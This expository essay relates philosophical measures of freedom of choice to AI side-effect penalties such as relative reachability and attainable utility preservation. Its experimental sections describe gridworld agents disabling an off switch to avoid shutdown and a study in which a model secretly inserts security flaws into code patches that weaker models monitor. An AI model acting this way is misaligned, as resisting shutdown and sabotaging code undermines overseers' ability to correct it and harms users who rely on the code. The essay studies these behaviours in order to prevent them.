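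Another version says that a new option adds more freedom the further it is from the nearest option already in the set. van Hees proves that no transitive ranking can satisfy this in general. His proof needs only four evenly spaced options, such as holidays of one, two, three and four weeks:

1. Start with {1, 4}. Adding 2 or adding 3 puts the new option at a distance of 1 from its nearest neighbour, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {1, 3, 4}.
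2. Start with {3, 4}. Adding 1 gives a distance of 2 and adding 2 gives a distance of 1, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
3. By transitivity, {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
4. Start with {2, 4}. Adding 1 or adding 3 gives a distance of 1, so {1, 2, 4} ~ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts step 3.

He gets a similar result, with slightly different axioms, if the distance is to the furthest member instead. The weakness of each rule is that it uses only one distance.

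Nehring and Puppe (2002), in *A Theory of Diversity*, had biodiversity in mind as well as choice, and asked how Noah should rank the sets of species he might save. They list attributes instead of measuring distances. The diversity of a set is the sum of the values of all the attributes that at least one of its members has:

D(A) = Σ λ(F), over all attributes F that some option in A has

where λ(F) is the value of attribute F. As an invented example, let "runs on rails" and "is a bus" be worth 4 each, and let each colour be worth 1. A green train, a red bus and a blue bus each score 5 alone, so the no-choice axiom happens to hold. The train and the red bus together score 4 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 10, while the two buses score 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. From the full set, which scores 11, losing the blue bus costs 1 and losing the train costs 5. Independence fails, as Pattanaik and Xu thought it should.

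The diversity sum equals Kreps's sum if each attribute F is treated as a possible taste, which gives utility λ(F) to any option with the attribute and 0 to any other. The best available option for that taste is then worth λ(F) if some member of the set has the attribute and 0 if none does. Nehring's *Preference For Flexibility And Freedom Of Choice In A Savage Framework* develops this connection and uses it to give a short proof of Kreps's theorem. A diversity measure therefore still depends on what people might want, although it appears not to. Someone has to decide that running on rails matters four times as much as being red, and the obvious reason is that a traveller might care about it.

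### Does it matter whether the options are any good?

Sen rejects counting for a more basic reason in his 1990 reply to Pattanaik and Xu, *Welfare, Freedom and Social Choice*. He thinks the mistake is to leave out preferences altogether, and that the problem with near-duplicate buses results from this. In an example that Foster takes from Sen, one person has three options that are great, terrific and wonderful, and another has three that are bad, awful and dismal. If we only count options, the two are equally free. Sen thinks freedom is the ability to live as one has reason to want, so it makes no sense to measure someone's freedom without considering what their options are worth.

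In 1991 Sen proposed a partial ranking that takes more than the best option into account. Set A offers at least as much freedom as set B if each option in B can be paired with a different option in A that is at least as good. If the good options score 9, 8 and 7 and the bad ones score 3, 2 and 1, then 9 pairs with 3, 8 with 2 and 7 with 1, so the good set ranks higher. But a set scoring {9, 1} and a set scoring {8, 3} are unranked, because the first has the better best option and the second has the better second-best. A single option scoring 9 doesn't outrank the three bad ones either, because it can be paired with only one of them. Foster finds that with five options in a strict order of preference, about 15% of comparisons between sets are unranked.

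Sen accepts gaps like these, as he accepted disagreements about the relative weights of health and literacy. Arrow did not, and insisted that a usable concept of freedom "must lead to a complete ordering". The usual penalty also needs a complete ordering, because the agent has to subtract some number. The gaps could still be useful. If an agent only removes options, the pairing rule always ranks the result lower, so the unranked cases are those where the agent trades one option for another. A designer might reasonably have the agent stop and ask in those cases.

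Defenders of value-free measures, including van Hees and Cote, reply that Sen confuses how much freedom people have with how valuable it is. Cote holds that the quality of someone's options affects the value of their freedom but not its extent. This view lets us say, sensibly, that a person has a great deal of freedom, most of it useless. Carter adds a practical argument: we often can't tell which options matter to whom, and liberals think a state should not try to. That argument has some force for a machine that knows little about the people around it. But a penalty is supposed to reflect how bad a loss is. If the amount of freedom leaves out the worth of the options, the designer has to put it back when converting amounts into penalties, so for this purpose Sen's opponents only postpone the judgement he asks for.

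The economist Robert Sugden, who finds Sen's approach illiberal, presses a different question, about whose judgement it should be. In work with Peter Jones, and again in 1998, he proposed consulting all the preferences that a reasonable person in the same position might have. An option is significant in a set if some reasonable person would choose it over everything else there. It seems natural to say that adding a significant option increases freedom and adding an insignificant one leaves it unchanged. Jones and Sugden found that these two principles conflict with indifference between no-choice situations. Let x be a fresh meal and y a spoiled one, so that every reasonable person prefers x:

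1. Adding x to {y} adds a significant option, so {x, y} ≻ {y}.
2. Neither {x} nor {y} offers a choice, so {y} ~ {x}.
3. Adding y to {x} adds an insignificant option, so {x} ~ {x, y}.
4. From steps 2 and 3, {y} ~ {x, y}, which contradicts step 1.

Most people, including Sen, would drop the second step. Sugden instead objects to the first principle. If freedom matters because making choices develops a person's judgement, as John Stuart Mill thought, then adding an obviously superior option can reduce freedom. Someone choosing between three closely matched careers has to think hard about what kind of life to lead. If they are also offered a fourth that is plainly better, they no longer have to.

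Sen can answer by separating two aspects of freedom, the opportunity to achieve things and the process of choosing. The fourth career may spare the person a valuable exercise in deliberation, but it widens what they can achieve, which is what capability sets describe. This answer seems right, though it means that no ranking of option sets can cover everything people value in being free to choose. Sugden later concluded, in a 2003 article on opportunity as a space for individuality, that the value of such opportunity is real but impossible to measure. Valuing individuality is in tension with drawing up a fixed list of reasonable tastes, since people who develop in their own way may come to want things that nobody thought to put on the list.

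### What a penalty would inherit

A designer who builds one of these rules into a penalty also builds in its blind spots:

| Rule | Ignores | Overcounts | Needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | How good the options are and how much they differ | Near-duplicates and options nobody wants | What counts as one option |
| Best option | Everything the person is not expected to choose | A supposed favourite, if the prediction is wrong | The person's utilities |
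| Many tastes | Options that are no taste's first choice, including backups | Tastes the person will never have | The possible tastes, with utilities on a common scale |
| Attributes | Any attribute missing from the list | Attributes that make no difference to the person | The attributes and their values |
| Sen's pairing | The size of a loss | Bad options, since each one still improves a set | The person's order of preference |

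The blind spots are more serious when an agent can offset losses with gains. If the rule only counts options, an agent that closes the railway could avoid a penalty by opening a second bus route beside the first. Under the attribute rule, with the values given above, replacing the train with a blue bus is a loss of 4, but the agent could offset it by running buses in four new colours. Penalising losses without crediting gains would close this loophole, but it would also penalise replacing a dangerous old bridge with a safe new one, unless the rule recognises that the new bridge takes people to the same place.

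## Penalties on what the agent can still attain

The two main penalties on lost options are relative reachability and attainable utility preservation (AUP). Each uses a list of things the agent might bring about. The agent compares how attainable each item is after its action with how attainable it is in the baseline, and the penalty adds up the differences. A gain on one item never cancels a loss on another, so the agent can't offset the loss of a railway with a new bus route.

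A single overall measure of what an agent can attain can miss the loss of a particular option. Krakovna and colleagues show this with empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can influence future states. If one state becomes unreachable and another becomes reachable, the agent's empowerment can stay the same, and a penalty for reduced empowerment would then not apply.

Relative reachability uses a list of states and penalises only losses in the agent's ability to reach them, whereas AUP uses a list of reward functions and penalises gains in the agent's ability to optimise them as heavily as losses.

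### Relative reachability

Reachability measures how surely and how soon the agent can get from state x to state y:

R(x; y) = max over π of E[ γᵣ^N ]

Here N is the number of steps that policy π takes to get from x to y, and γᵣ is a discount factor. If the quickest route takes exactly three steps and γᵣ is 0.9, then R is 0.9³ = 0.729. If there is no route, N is infinite and R is 0. If γᵣ = 1, the number of steps doesn't affect R, which is then the agent's highest achievable probability of ever getting from x to y.

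The simplest penalty based on this definition measures how hard it is to get from the current state s to the baseline b:

unreachability = 1 − R(s; b)

This equals 1 as soon as the agent has done anything irreversible, however small. Relative reachability instead averages the loss of reachability over the set S of all states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ over x in S of max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 )

Krakovna and colleagues consider a case with two vases and no discounting. There are four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. While both are whole, the agent can reach all four. After breaking the first, it can reach only two, so the penalty is 2/4 = 0.5. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, so the penalty is 3/4 = 0.75. The unreachability penalty would be 1 in both cases.

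The same calculation with more vases shows a weakness. With n vases there are 2ⁿ states, and each breakage halves the number the agent can still reach. The penalty for breaking k vases is therefore 1 − 1/2ᵏ, which is 0.5 for one vase and just under 1 for a hundred. Relative reachability penalizes breaking a hundred vases more than breaking one, but less than twice as much. The fourth vase adds only about 0.06. This happens because each state describes all the vases at once, so the first breakage already makes half the states unreachable.

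Designers could change this by weighting the states. Krakovna and colleagues also suggest weights, though their reason is that people value the reachability of some states much more than others. They propose learning the weights from human feedback. In large worlds, an agent may never return to exactly the same state, so they also describe a version that gives credit for reaching similar states, which requires someone to define similarity. All of these versions measure how hard a state is to reach only by the time it takes, so a state one step away counts as almost fully reachable even if that step would be ruinous.

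### The Box environment

Krakovna and colleagues compared the measures in a gridworld called Box, from a 2017 suite of safety tests. A box blocks the agent's way to a goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer path, it pushes the box to the right and can later push it back.

Pushing the box right and pushing it into the corner are both irreversible in the strict sense. Even if the agent pushes the box right and then back, it ends up on the other side of the box, so the original state never recurs. The unreachability penalty is therefore 1 for both moves and gives the agent no reason to take the longer path that avoids the corner. The relative reachability penalty is higher for the corner, because every state with the box elsewhere becomes unreachable.

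The agent received 50 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for each move. On a scale where the safe path scores 1 and the corner scores 0, agents with either no penalty or the unreachability penalty scored 0. Agents with relative reachability or a version of AUP scored close to 1, whichever baseline the researchers used.

These scores depend on a favourable choice of weight. For each penalty, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best by the designer's true preferences, which the agent did not observe. The experiment shows that a suitable weight exists for relative reachability, but a designer who can't measure the true preferences might not find it.

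### Attainable utility preservation

AUP replaces the list of states with a set of auxiliary reward functions. For an action a in state s, the penalty is the total change in the auxiliary Q-values compared with the no-op:

PENALTY(s, a) = Σ over i of | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) |

Qᵢ is the Q-value when auxiliary reward i is the only reward. Turner and colleagues then divide the penalty by what the agent could attain after doing nothing, and multiply it by a weight λ:

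SCALE(s) = Σ over i of Qᵢ(s, ∅)

new reward = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

This example works through one step with invented numbers. A robot carrying a box stands right in front of the vase, and γ is 0.9. One auxiliary reward gives 1 when the robot puts flowers in the vase, which would take three steps. The other gives 1 when the robot reaches a charger on the far side, which takes three steps through the vase or five around it. If the robot does nothing for one step, each goal takes four steps in total and is worth 0.9³ = 0.729. If it steps to the side to go around, each takes five steps in total and is worth 0.9⁴, or about 0.656.

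| First step | Flowers | Charger | Penalty | Penalty ÷ scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0 | 0 |
| Through the vase | 0 | 0.810 | 0.729 + 0.081 = 0.810 | 0.556 |
| Around the vase | 0.656 | 0.656 | 0.073 + 0.073 = 0.146 | 0.100 |

With λ = 0.67, the default in Turner and colleagues' experiments, the penalty is about 0.37 for the step through the vase and about 0.07 for the step around it. If the robot's actual task is the one in the first vase example, the short route is worth 0.139 more. The penalties differ by about 0.31, which is larger, so the robot goes around the vase (leaving aside the penalties on later steps).

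Dividing by the scale makes the units of the auxiliary rewards irrelevant, provided all the rewards share them. Multiplying both rewards by ten changes nothing, but multiplying only the charger's reward by ten changes the scaled penalties to about 0.19 for the path through the vase and 0.10 for the path around it. After weighting, the difference is only 0.06, so the robot breaks the vase. The scale of Ana's possible tastes raised the same difficulty.

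### Why penalise gains

In the table, 0.081 of the penalty for going through the vase comes from the robot getting closer to the charger, not from any damage. This seems odd, because nobody minds if an agent becomes better able to do what its designers want.

Turner and colleagues penalize gains as well as losses because designers must also remain able to correct the agent. Suppose the designers notice a mistake in its reward function and are about to switch it off. If the agent does nothing, it will soon be unable to earn any auxiliary rewards. If it hides somewhere in the factory, it can still earn all of them. Hiding is therefore a gain on every auxiliary reward compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would be zero, while a penalty on absolute change would be large. The penalty on absolute change would also be large if the agent switched itself off without being asked,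 since it would lose everything it could have attained.

Krakovna and colleagues found some support for this argument in a gridworld with an off switch. Their baseline was a world in which the agent had never acted. Agents penalised only for losses disabled the switch, while agents penalised for absolute change left it alone. The pattern did not hold in another gridworld, where interruption left the agent stuck instead of ending the episode. The argument therefore depends on how the designer models shutdown.

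Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising gains can also hinder an agent from making changes that people want. For example, an agent that repairs a bridge incurs a penalty for each of the many things the repair makes attainable. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) keeps AUP's comparison with the no-op but penalises only negative effects.

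AUP measures what the agent itself can attain, as *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) points out, and the case for penalising gains also relies on this. An agent that can attain more may be harder to switch off, which is a reason to penalise its gains. That reason doesn't apply if Ana can attain more because the agent has repaired a cycle path.

### Five gridworlds

In 2019, Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five gridworlds. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, for at most 20 steps, and it earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. Causing the side effect lowered its performance score by 2, but the agent never observed this deduction. Completing the task therefore scored 1 without the side effect and −1 with it.

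By default, AUP used 30 auxiliary reward functions, each giving every state a random value between 0 and 1. These functions contained no information about crates, people or switches. The full version of AUP used a perfect model of the gridworld to look nine steps ahead. A model-free version learned from experience and compared each action with doing nothing for one step (a no-op).

| Gridworld | Side effect | No penalty | Full AUP | Model-free AUP | Losses-only AUP | Relative reachability |
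|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Damage | Bumping into a pacing person | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Correction | Disabling the off switch | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Offset | Rescuing a vase, then putting it back in danger | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |

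Offset and Interference mainly test the choice of baseline. Correction is the hardest for AUP. The agent will be switched off after two steps, before it can reach the goal, unless it disables the switch. The best outcome is for the agent to leave the switch alone and earn nothing.

The model-free version disables the switch because Q-values are calculated as if the agent will behave optimally after the first step. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a single auxiliary reward that pays 1 for every step the agent is on. By their calculation, disabling the switch immediately is worth 1/(1 − γ), which is 250 at their discount factor of 0.996. Doing nothing for one step is worth γ/(1 − γ), or 249, because the agent could still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, whereas a comparison with actually being switched off would make it 250. The full version solves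 this by comparing two longer sequences. In one, the agent acts and then does nothing until the ninth step. In the other, it does nothing throughout and is off by the ninth step.

Raising the penalty weight λ is not a practical alternative, because the model-free agent leaves the switch alone only when λ is above 1, and at those values it never finishes a task. Reaching a goal ends the episode, after which the agent can attain nothing more. The scaled penalty for finishing is therefore 1, and the net reward, 1 − λ, is negative.

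Surprisingly, five random reward functions were enough. Turner and colleagues argue that if the abilities to pursue different goals were unrelated, designers would need an enormous number of reward functions before one happened to resemble the goal they had in mind. They conclude that these abilities rise and fall together. That seems right for the gridworlds, which have only dozens of states. A crate stuck in a corner makes a large share of them unreachable, which changes the agent's ability to earn almost any random reward. When a person can no longer cycle to work, a far smaller share of a city's states is affected, so the agent's ability to earn five random rewards might barely change.

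The table probably makes relative reachability look worse than it is, because the tested version penalised only losses and used a different baseline from full AUP. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, infers from the results for the other variants that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and absolute changes. AUP's clearer advantage is that it needs less computation. Relative reachability requires a value for every pair of states, or a million values for a world with a thousand states, while AUP requires one Q-function for each auxiliary reward.

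### One auxiliary reward in SafeLife

SafeLife, the suite based on the Game of Life, has billions of possible states, far too many for an agent to learn the value of a random reward on each. In their 2020 study, Turner and colleagues generated an auxiliary reward in another way:

1. The agent moves at random for 100,000 steps and records what it observes.
2. An autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and reconstruct it, reduces each observation to a single number. This number is the auxiliary reward.
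3. For a million steps, another network learns how much of this reward the agent could attain after each action.
4. The agent trains on its real task for 3.9 million steps, with a penalty for changes in that attainable amount. The weight rises gradually from 0.001 to 0.1.

The researchers compared this agent with one trained by the same standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, without a penalty:

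| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few fragile cells | 28% | Slightly higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Build patterns, more fragile cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |

The figures vary considerably with the agent's training worlds. In a separate set of runs on the first task with the same settings, the penalised agent caused just over half the side effects of the unpenalised one, rather than 28%. Turner and colleagues also tested the agents in their training worlds, and side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds. Even with the worst configuration of AUP, the agent caused fewer side effects than it did without a penalty.

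Turner and colleagues prove a bound that helps explain why agents trained with AUP earned more reward than agents penalized for changed cells. If the agent can get from either of two states to the other within k steps, then for any auxiliary reward between 0 and 1, the attainable values of the two states differ by at most (1 − γᵏ)/(1 − γ). With the γ of 0.97 used in SafeLife, this limit is about 2 for a change the agent can undo in two steps and about 33 for a permanent change. An agent can therefore move crates out of its way with little penalty.

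Other results are harder to explain. Adding auxiliary rewards reduced side effects in the gridworlds, but in SafeLife one worked well and four or eight worked poorly. Turner and colleagues suspect that attainable values are so closely correlated across goals that a single goal is enough, but that doesn't explain why more should be worse. They also suggest that the penalty may have helped the agent learn its task, which would account for the higher rewards. When they replaced the autoencoder with a random weighted sum of the image, side effects fell substantially only in the task with new cells. Nobody chose the auxiliary reward to represent anything in particular, so it's hard to say what ability the agent was preserving when it left the green cells alone.

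### From attainable value to overseers' scores

These experiments are now part of the field's history. Many of today's agents are language models that write code and operate software, and nobody can list all the states such an agent might reach or compute its optimal Q-values. Krakovna and colleagues had already warned that exact relative reachability was impractical beyond gridworlds.

Later work keeps parts of the idea. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) lists relative reachability as a forerunner of checks on language-model agents, such as POLAR, a guard that blocks actions that are hard to reverse. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives agents that are meant to accept correction five objectives in a strict order of priority, one of which is an extension of AUP.

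The most direct successor is *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, from May 2026. It keeps AUP's formula but replaces the Q-values with scores q₁, …, qₙ from any overseers the designer has, such as smaller language models:

Δ(s, a) = Σ over i of | qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀) |

Here a₀ is a cautious default action, which need not be a no-op. The agent chooses the action with the highest value of U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a), where U is its own estimate of how useful the action is. After each decision, the system observes a loss ℓ between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weight:

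new λ = old λ + η(ℓ − α)

The designer sets the step size η and the target loss rate α. With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, one harmful outcome (ℓ = 1) raises λ by 0.285, and each harmless one lowers it by 0.015. Nineteen harmless outcomes therefore cancel one harmful outcome, so λ has no net change when one outcome in 20 is harmful, which is the 5% target rate.

The method guarantees that the average loss after T decisions is at most α + ((λ* − λ₀)/η + 1)/T, where λ₀ is the starting weight and λ* is a weight high enough to make the agent always choose the default. If λ* is 3 and λ₀ is 0, the second term is 3.7 percentage points after 300 decisions and 0.37 after 3,000. The guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, but it requires that the default never causes a loss, that every other action has a penalty above zero, and that someone reports the losses. Noisy or delayed reports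 weaken the bound but don't remove it.

The main experiment used 300 real software issues. For each one, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a thorough, a medium and a minimal patch, with the minimal patch as the default. Half the time, on average, Sonnet had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the thorough patch. Ten copies of a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each patch after seeing only four random files from the project.

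| Rule | Flawed patches deployed | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Always the minimal patch | 0.0% | 12.0% |
| 5% target | 5.0% | 14.3% |
| 10% target | 9.7% | 15.3% |
| 25% target | 21.0% | 19.7% |
| Always the thorough patch | 55.0% | 29.0% |

The rates of flawed patches stay close to or below their targets, but the update rule would ensure this even with poor overseers. The share of issues solved is a better test of the penalty, and by that measure the penalty adds little. A designer could ignore the overseers and choose the thorough patch at random 9% of the time and the minimal patch otherwise. The designer would then deploy about 5% flawed patches and solve about 13.5% of the issues, compared with 14.3% with the penalty. Calibration is more useful when conditions change. In a test where the share of sabotaged patches jumped from 20% to 80%, the calibrated rule deployed 6.1% flawed patches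 against a 5% target, while a majority vote with an adjustable threshold deployed 18.2%.

Results were better in text-based adventure games that track ethical violations. In one game, a 15% target reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. In another, a 10% target reduced them from 30% to 8.2%, and the agent kept 76% of its reward.

A gridworld experiment compared the calibrated agent with fixed-weight AUP. The agent crosses cells inhabited by eight species, which are plentiful in summer and sparse in winter. Both agents took harmful steps at nearly the same rate, about 22.5%, but the calibrated agent earned a reward of 70 and the fixed-weight agent 62. In a sample winter run, the calibrated agent visited 36 cells, compared with 19 for the fixed-weight agent, but did more harm (55 compared with 19). Calibration brings the rate of harmful steps close to a target that the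 designer still has to choose.

When the scores are opinions about an action, keeping the absolute value penalises an action for scoring above the default as much as for scoring below it. If an overseer gives the default, a minimal patch, 6 out of 10, a thorough patch that earns 9 gets the same penalty as one that earns 3. Turner and colleagues penalised gains in what an agent could attain because such gains might come from avoiding correction, but that concern doesn't apply to a patch that looks safer than the default.

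The scores in the coding and game experiments also don't measure what anyone can still attain. Ten reviewers could approve a patch that permanently deletes a feature some users depend on, and the penalty would be small if they scored the patch about the same as the default. The formula could use a score for the options those users have left, but someone would first have to define one.

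## How far the penalties correspond to capability sets

Unlike the overseers' scores, relative reachability and AUP measure what someone can still attain. Writing Sen's approach in the same mathematics makes it easier to judge whether these penalties measure anything like a capability set. Aguilera, Osman and Curto (2025), in *Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development*, express the approach as a Markov decision process. They plan to use the model to simulate policies on homelessness in Barcelona but have not yet reported simulation results.

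The decision-maker in their model is a person. The state contains the person's resources, characteristics and preferences. Transition probabilities represent conversion factors; for example, a person who can't ride a bicycle has no chance of getting to work by bicycle. The actions open to the person represent capabilities, and those the person takes represent functionings. Rewards represent needs and values, which determine what the person chooses.

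Their example concerns two sick people, only one of whom is registered as a resident. Receiving medical attention leads to better health and a reward of 10, while going without leads to worse health and −10. A legal rule keeps unregistered people out of primary care, so only the registered person can receive attention. Both value health equally, but the highest reward the registered person can attain is 10, and the other's is −10. A registered person who refused treatment would end up just as sick as the unregistered one but would have had the option of treatment, which is the same distinction Sen draws between fasting and starving.

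Aguilera and colleagues treat a capability as an action that the person can take now. Sen's capability set contains achievements, which may take many steps, so a closer counterpart is everything the person can bring about by some sequence of actions. Parikh (2025), in *A Model for the Capability Approach*, allows for such sequences. Each person i has some basic procedures that change the world, such as walking to a bus stop or taking a bus, and can carry them out one after another. If Cᵢ contains all the resulting sequences, and v(i, w) is how well off person i is in world w, then the most that i can achieve from w is:

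V(i, w) = max over f in Cᵢ of v(i, f(w))

Parikh imagines two men, Shiva and Jack, who have the same income and the same v, and are both at home drinking coffee. Both would like to see a film at a cinema a mile away, but Shiva is disabled, so Jack's V is higher. V has the same form as attainable utility, except that the index i specifies whose actions and whose values the formula uses.

### The correspondence, item by item

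| Sen's approach | Markov decision process | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability set | States the chooser can reach | Reachability of each state | Attainable value for each auxiliary reward |
| Realised functionings | The trajectory that actually occurs | Not scored | Not scored |
| Conversion factors | Transition probabilities | Affect what the agent can reach | Affect what the agent can attain |
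| Possible valuations | Reward functions | One per state, worth 1 there and 0 elsewhere | The auxiliary reward functions |
| The person | The chooser | The agent | The agent |

The two penalties can share a table because, as Krakovna and colleagues show, they are versions of one formula:

d(s; b) = Σ over x of wₓ × f( Vₓ(b) − Vₓ(s) )

Here x ranges over a list of things worth attaining, Vₓ is how attainable x is, and wₓ is its weight. In relative reachability, the function f keeps only losses, while in AUP it turns both losses and gains into positive numbers.

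The first row is the closest match, but a state describes the whole world, while a functioning vector describes one person's life. Suppose twelve states of a simulated city are compatible with Ana working and eating, and three with her staying at home hungry. If every state has equal weight, relative reachability gives the first combination four times the weight of the second, only because the designer described the working day in more detail.

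AUP has a different problem, which is that it can miss the loss of a combination of options when each option is still available separately. After the council closed the cycle path, Ana could still get to work or eat properly, but not both. Suppose a designer applied AUP's formula to her, with one auxiliary reward for getting to work and another for eating properly. She could attain 1 on each reward both before and after the closure, so the penalty would be zero. The penalty would reflect the closure only if the designer added a reward for doing both on the same day. Relative reachability avoids this problem if each state records both whether she got to work and whether she ate properly.

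The second row is a real difference from Sen, who gave weight to both outcomes and alternatives. The penalties score only the alternatives and leave outcomes to the task reward. An agent that made everyone miserable without affecting what they could attain would incur no penalty.

Conversion factors correspond well in form to transition probabilities. Closing a cycle path changes those probabilities, and both penalties can reflect this. But the probabilities in the agent's model describe the results of the agent's own actions. If the agent is a robot with legs, its model won't treat a flight of stairs as an obstacle, even though the stairs block someone in a wheelchair.

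Sen is concerned with what people have reason to value. A random auxiliary reward doesn't depend on anyone's reasons, so it is as likely to favour a crate in a corner as one in the middle of the room.

### Relative reachability as a count of lost options

In a world without chance, and with the reachability discount γᵣ set to 1, relative reachability reduces to counting:

1. R(x; y) is 1 if the agent can get from x to y, and 0 if it can't.
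2. Let B be the set of states the agent can reach from the baseline b, and A the set it can reach from the current state s. The term max( R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0 ) is then 1 for each state x that is in B but not in A, and 0 for every other state.
3. The penalty is therefore |B \ A| / |S|, where B \ A contains the states in B that are missing from A. This is the number of options lost, divided by the number of states.
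4. If A lies inside B, then |B \ A| = |B| − |A|. The penalty is the fall in Pattanaik and Xu's count, divided by the number of states.
5. If A contains states outside B, then |B \ A| = |B| − |A| + |A \ B|. The penalty exceeds the fall in the count by the number of options gained, again divided by |S|.

Suppose there are ten states, and the agent could reach five of them after doing nothing. If it acts and can then reach three of those five plus two others, it can still reach five states, but the penalty is 2/10. If it can instead reach three of the original five plus all five others, it can reach eight states, and the penalty is still 2/10.

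In a world where nothing moves unless the agent moves it, step 5 never applies to the agent's latest action. If the agent had done nothing, it would still be where it was, and from there it could reach s, as it just did, and everything reachable from s. In such a world, the agent can lose options by acting but never gain any, by this measure. It can have more options than the baseline only when waiting would have removed some, as when someone is about to switch it off.

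Other people's options don't follow this rule. If a robot repairs a bridge that Ana couldn't have repaired herself, her capability set grows. So whether to count gains matters little for an agent alone in a static world, but it is important for the people around it.

When outcomes are random or delays are discounted, R can take values between 0 and 1. With discounting, a state that has become slower to reach counts as partly lost. Counting the options in a capability set misses this loss, because each option is either in the set or not. The penalty is arguably the better measure here, since a commuter forced into a two-hour detour has lost something even if they can still get to work.

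### AUP as a fall in Kreps's measure

AUP matches a different measure of freedom. Consider an agent that acts once, which leaves it with a menu of outcomes, and then picks one outcome, which ends the episode. Assume there is no discounting and no auxiliary reward for the first action. The attainable value for auxiliary reward rᵢ is then the value of the best outcome on the menu. If B is the menu after doing nothing and A the menu after acting, the penalty before scaling is:

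PENALTY = Σ over i of | max over x in B of rᵢ(x) − max over x in A of rᵢ(x) |

If the agent has only removed options, every outcome in A is also in B, so no reward can have a higher maximum on A. The absolute value signs then make no difference, and the sum splits in two:

PENALTY = Σ over i of [ max over x in B of rᵢ(x) ] − Σ over i of [ max over x in A of rᵢ(x) ] = V(B) − V(A)

V is Kreps's measure, with auxiliary rewards in place of possible future tastes. Kraus and Sagi write that measure as a plain sum, as AUP does, while Sadowski includes a probability for each taste. The two versions are equivalent, because multiplying all the utilities for one taste by a constant has the same effect as changing its probability. A designer who scales up one auxiliary reward is in effect treating the corresponding taste as more likely.

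In the commute example, Ana's two possible moods, wanting exercise and wanting to read, serve as AUP's auxiliary rewards. With the bicycle, bus and train available, the attainable values are 6 and 5. Removing the train lowers the second value to 3, so the penalty is 2, the same as the fall in Kreps's measure from 11 to 9. Removing only the bus gives a penalty of zero, so AUP, like Kreps's measure, does not count the loss of a backup option.

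If options have value in Kreps's measure only as insurance against a change of mind, the measure arguably concerns prudence and not freedom. Nehring shows that sums of this kind can also represent a person who values freedom of choice for its own sake. The formula is therefore compatible with Sen's view that alternatives matter even when a person is certain what they will choose, but does not support it.

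AUP's penalty no longer equals the fall in Kreps's measure when the agent adds options. Suppose Ana has only the bus, with attainable values of 3 and 3, and the railway reopens, which changes them to 3 and 5. Kreps's measure rises by 2, but AUP imposes a penalty of 2. Now suppose she starts with a bicycle and the bus, and exchanges the bicycle for the train. Her values go from 6 and 3 to 3 and 5. Kreps's measure falls by 1, while AUP adds the loss of 3 to the gain of 2 and imposes a penalty of 5. A version that penalised only losses would impose a penalty of 0 for the reopened railway and 3 for the exchange.

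Counting, the best-option rule, Kreps's sum, the attribute measure and Sen's pairing all rank a set at least as high as any of its subsets. Foster notes that this presumes the added options are worth having and don't make choosing too costly. That is a reason to give little or no credit for some additions. AUP instead penalises an addition more heavily the more valuable it is.

### What random rewards measure

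In the gridworld experiments, Turner and colleagues drew the value of each state at random between 0 and 1. In the one-shot setting, the best of n such values is n/(n + 1) on average, so a menu of one outcome is worth 1/2, a menu of two 2/3 and a menu of three 3/4. Multiplying these numbers by four gives 2, 8/3 and 3, the values obtained by treating every preference ordering as equally likely. With enough random rewards, AUP therefore ranks menus by size, and adding a second bus of another colour counts as much as adding a train.

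AUP penalizes the loss of one option more when the agent has fewer options to begin with. After scaling, the penalty is the proportion of V(B) that the agent loses. That proportion is 25% when the agent goes from two options to one, and 0.01% when it goes from 100 to 99, so the scaled penalty behaves more like the logarithm of the number of options than like the number itself.

### The robot on the ramp

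Both derivations would work for any chooser, including a person. But the published penalties always take the maximum over the agent's own policies, so they measure the agent's option set.

Suppose Mira uses a wheelchair and lives in a building whose only step-free exit is a ramp. There are five places she goes: her home, a pharmacy, a library, a café and a park. A delivery robot finishes its round, parks on the ramp and goes idle. Mira can't move it and can't reach anyone who could. As it happens, she had decided to stay at home that day, and she never notices the robot. Compare this with the robot stopping beside the ramp:

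- The change in Mira's outcome is 0. She spends the day at home either way, and she doesn't even have the unpleasant feeling of being trapped.
- The robot's loss of reachability is 0. It could drive off the ramp and go to any of the five places.
- Mira's loss of reachability is (5 − 1)/5 = 4/5, because she can now reach only her home.

The robot will stay on the ramp, but its loss is zero because the formula depends only on what it could do. Adding Mira's location to the state would not help, since the robot could drive away and wait for her to go out. Discounting helps very little. If γᵣ is 0.99 and the robot needs one extra step to leave the ramp, the penalty is at most 0.01.

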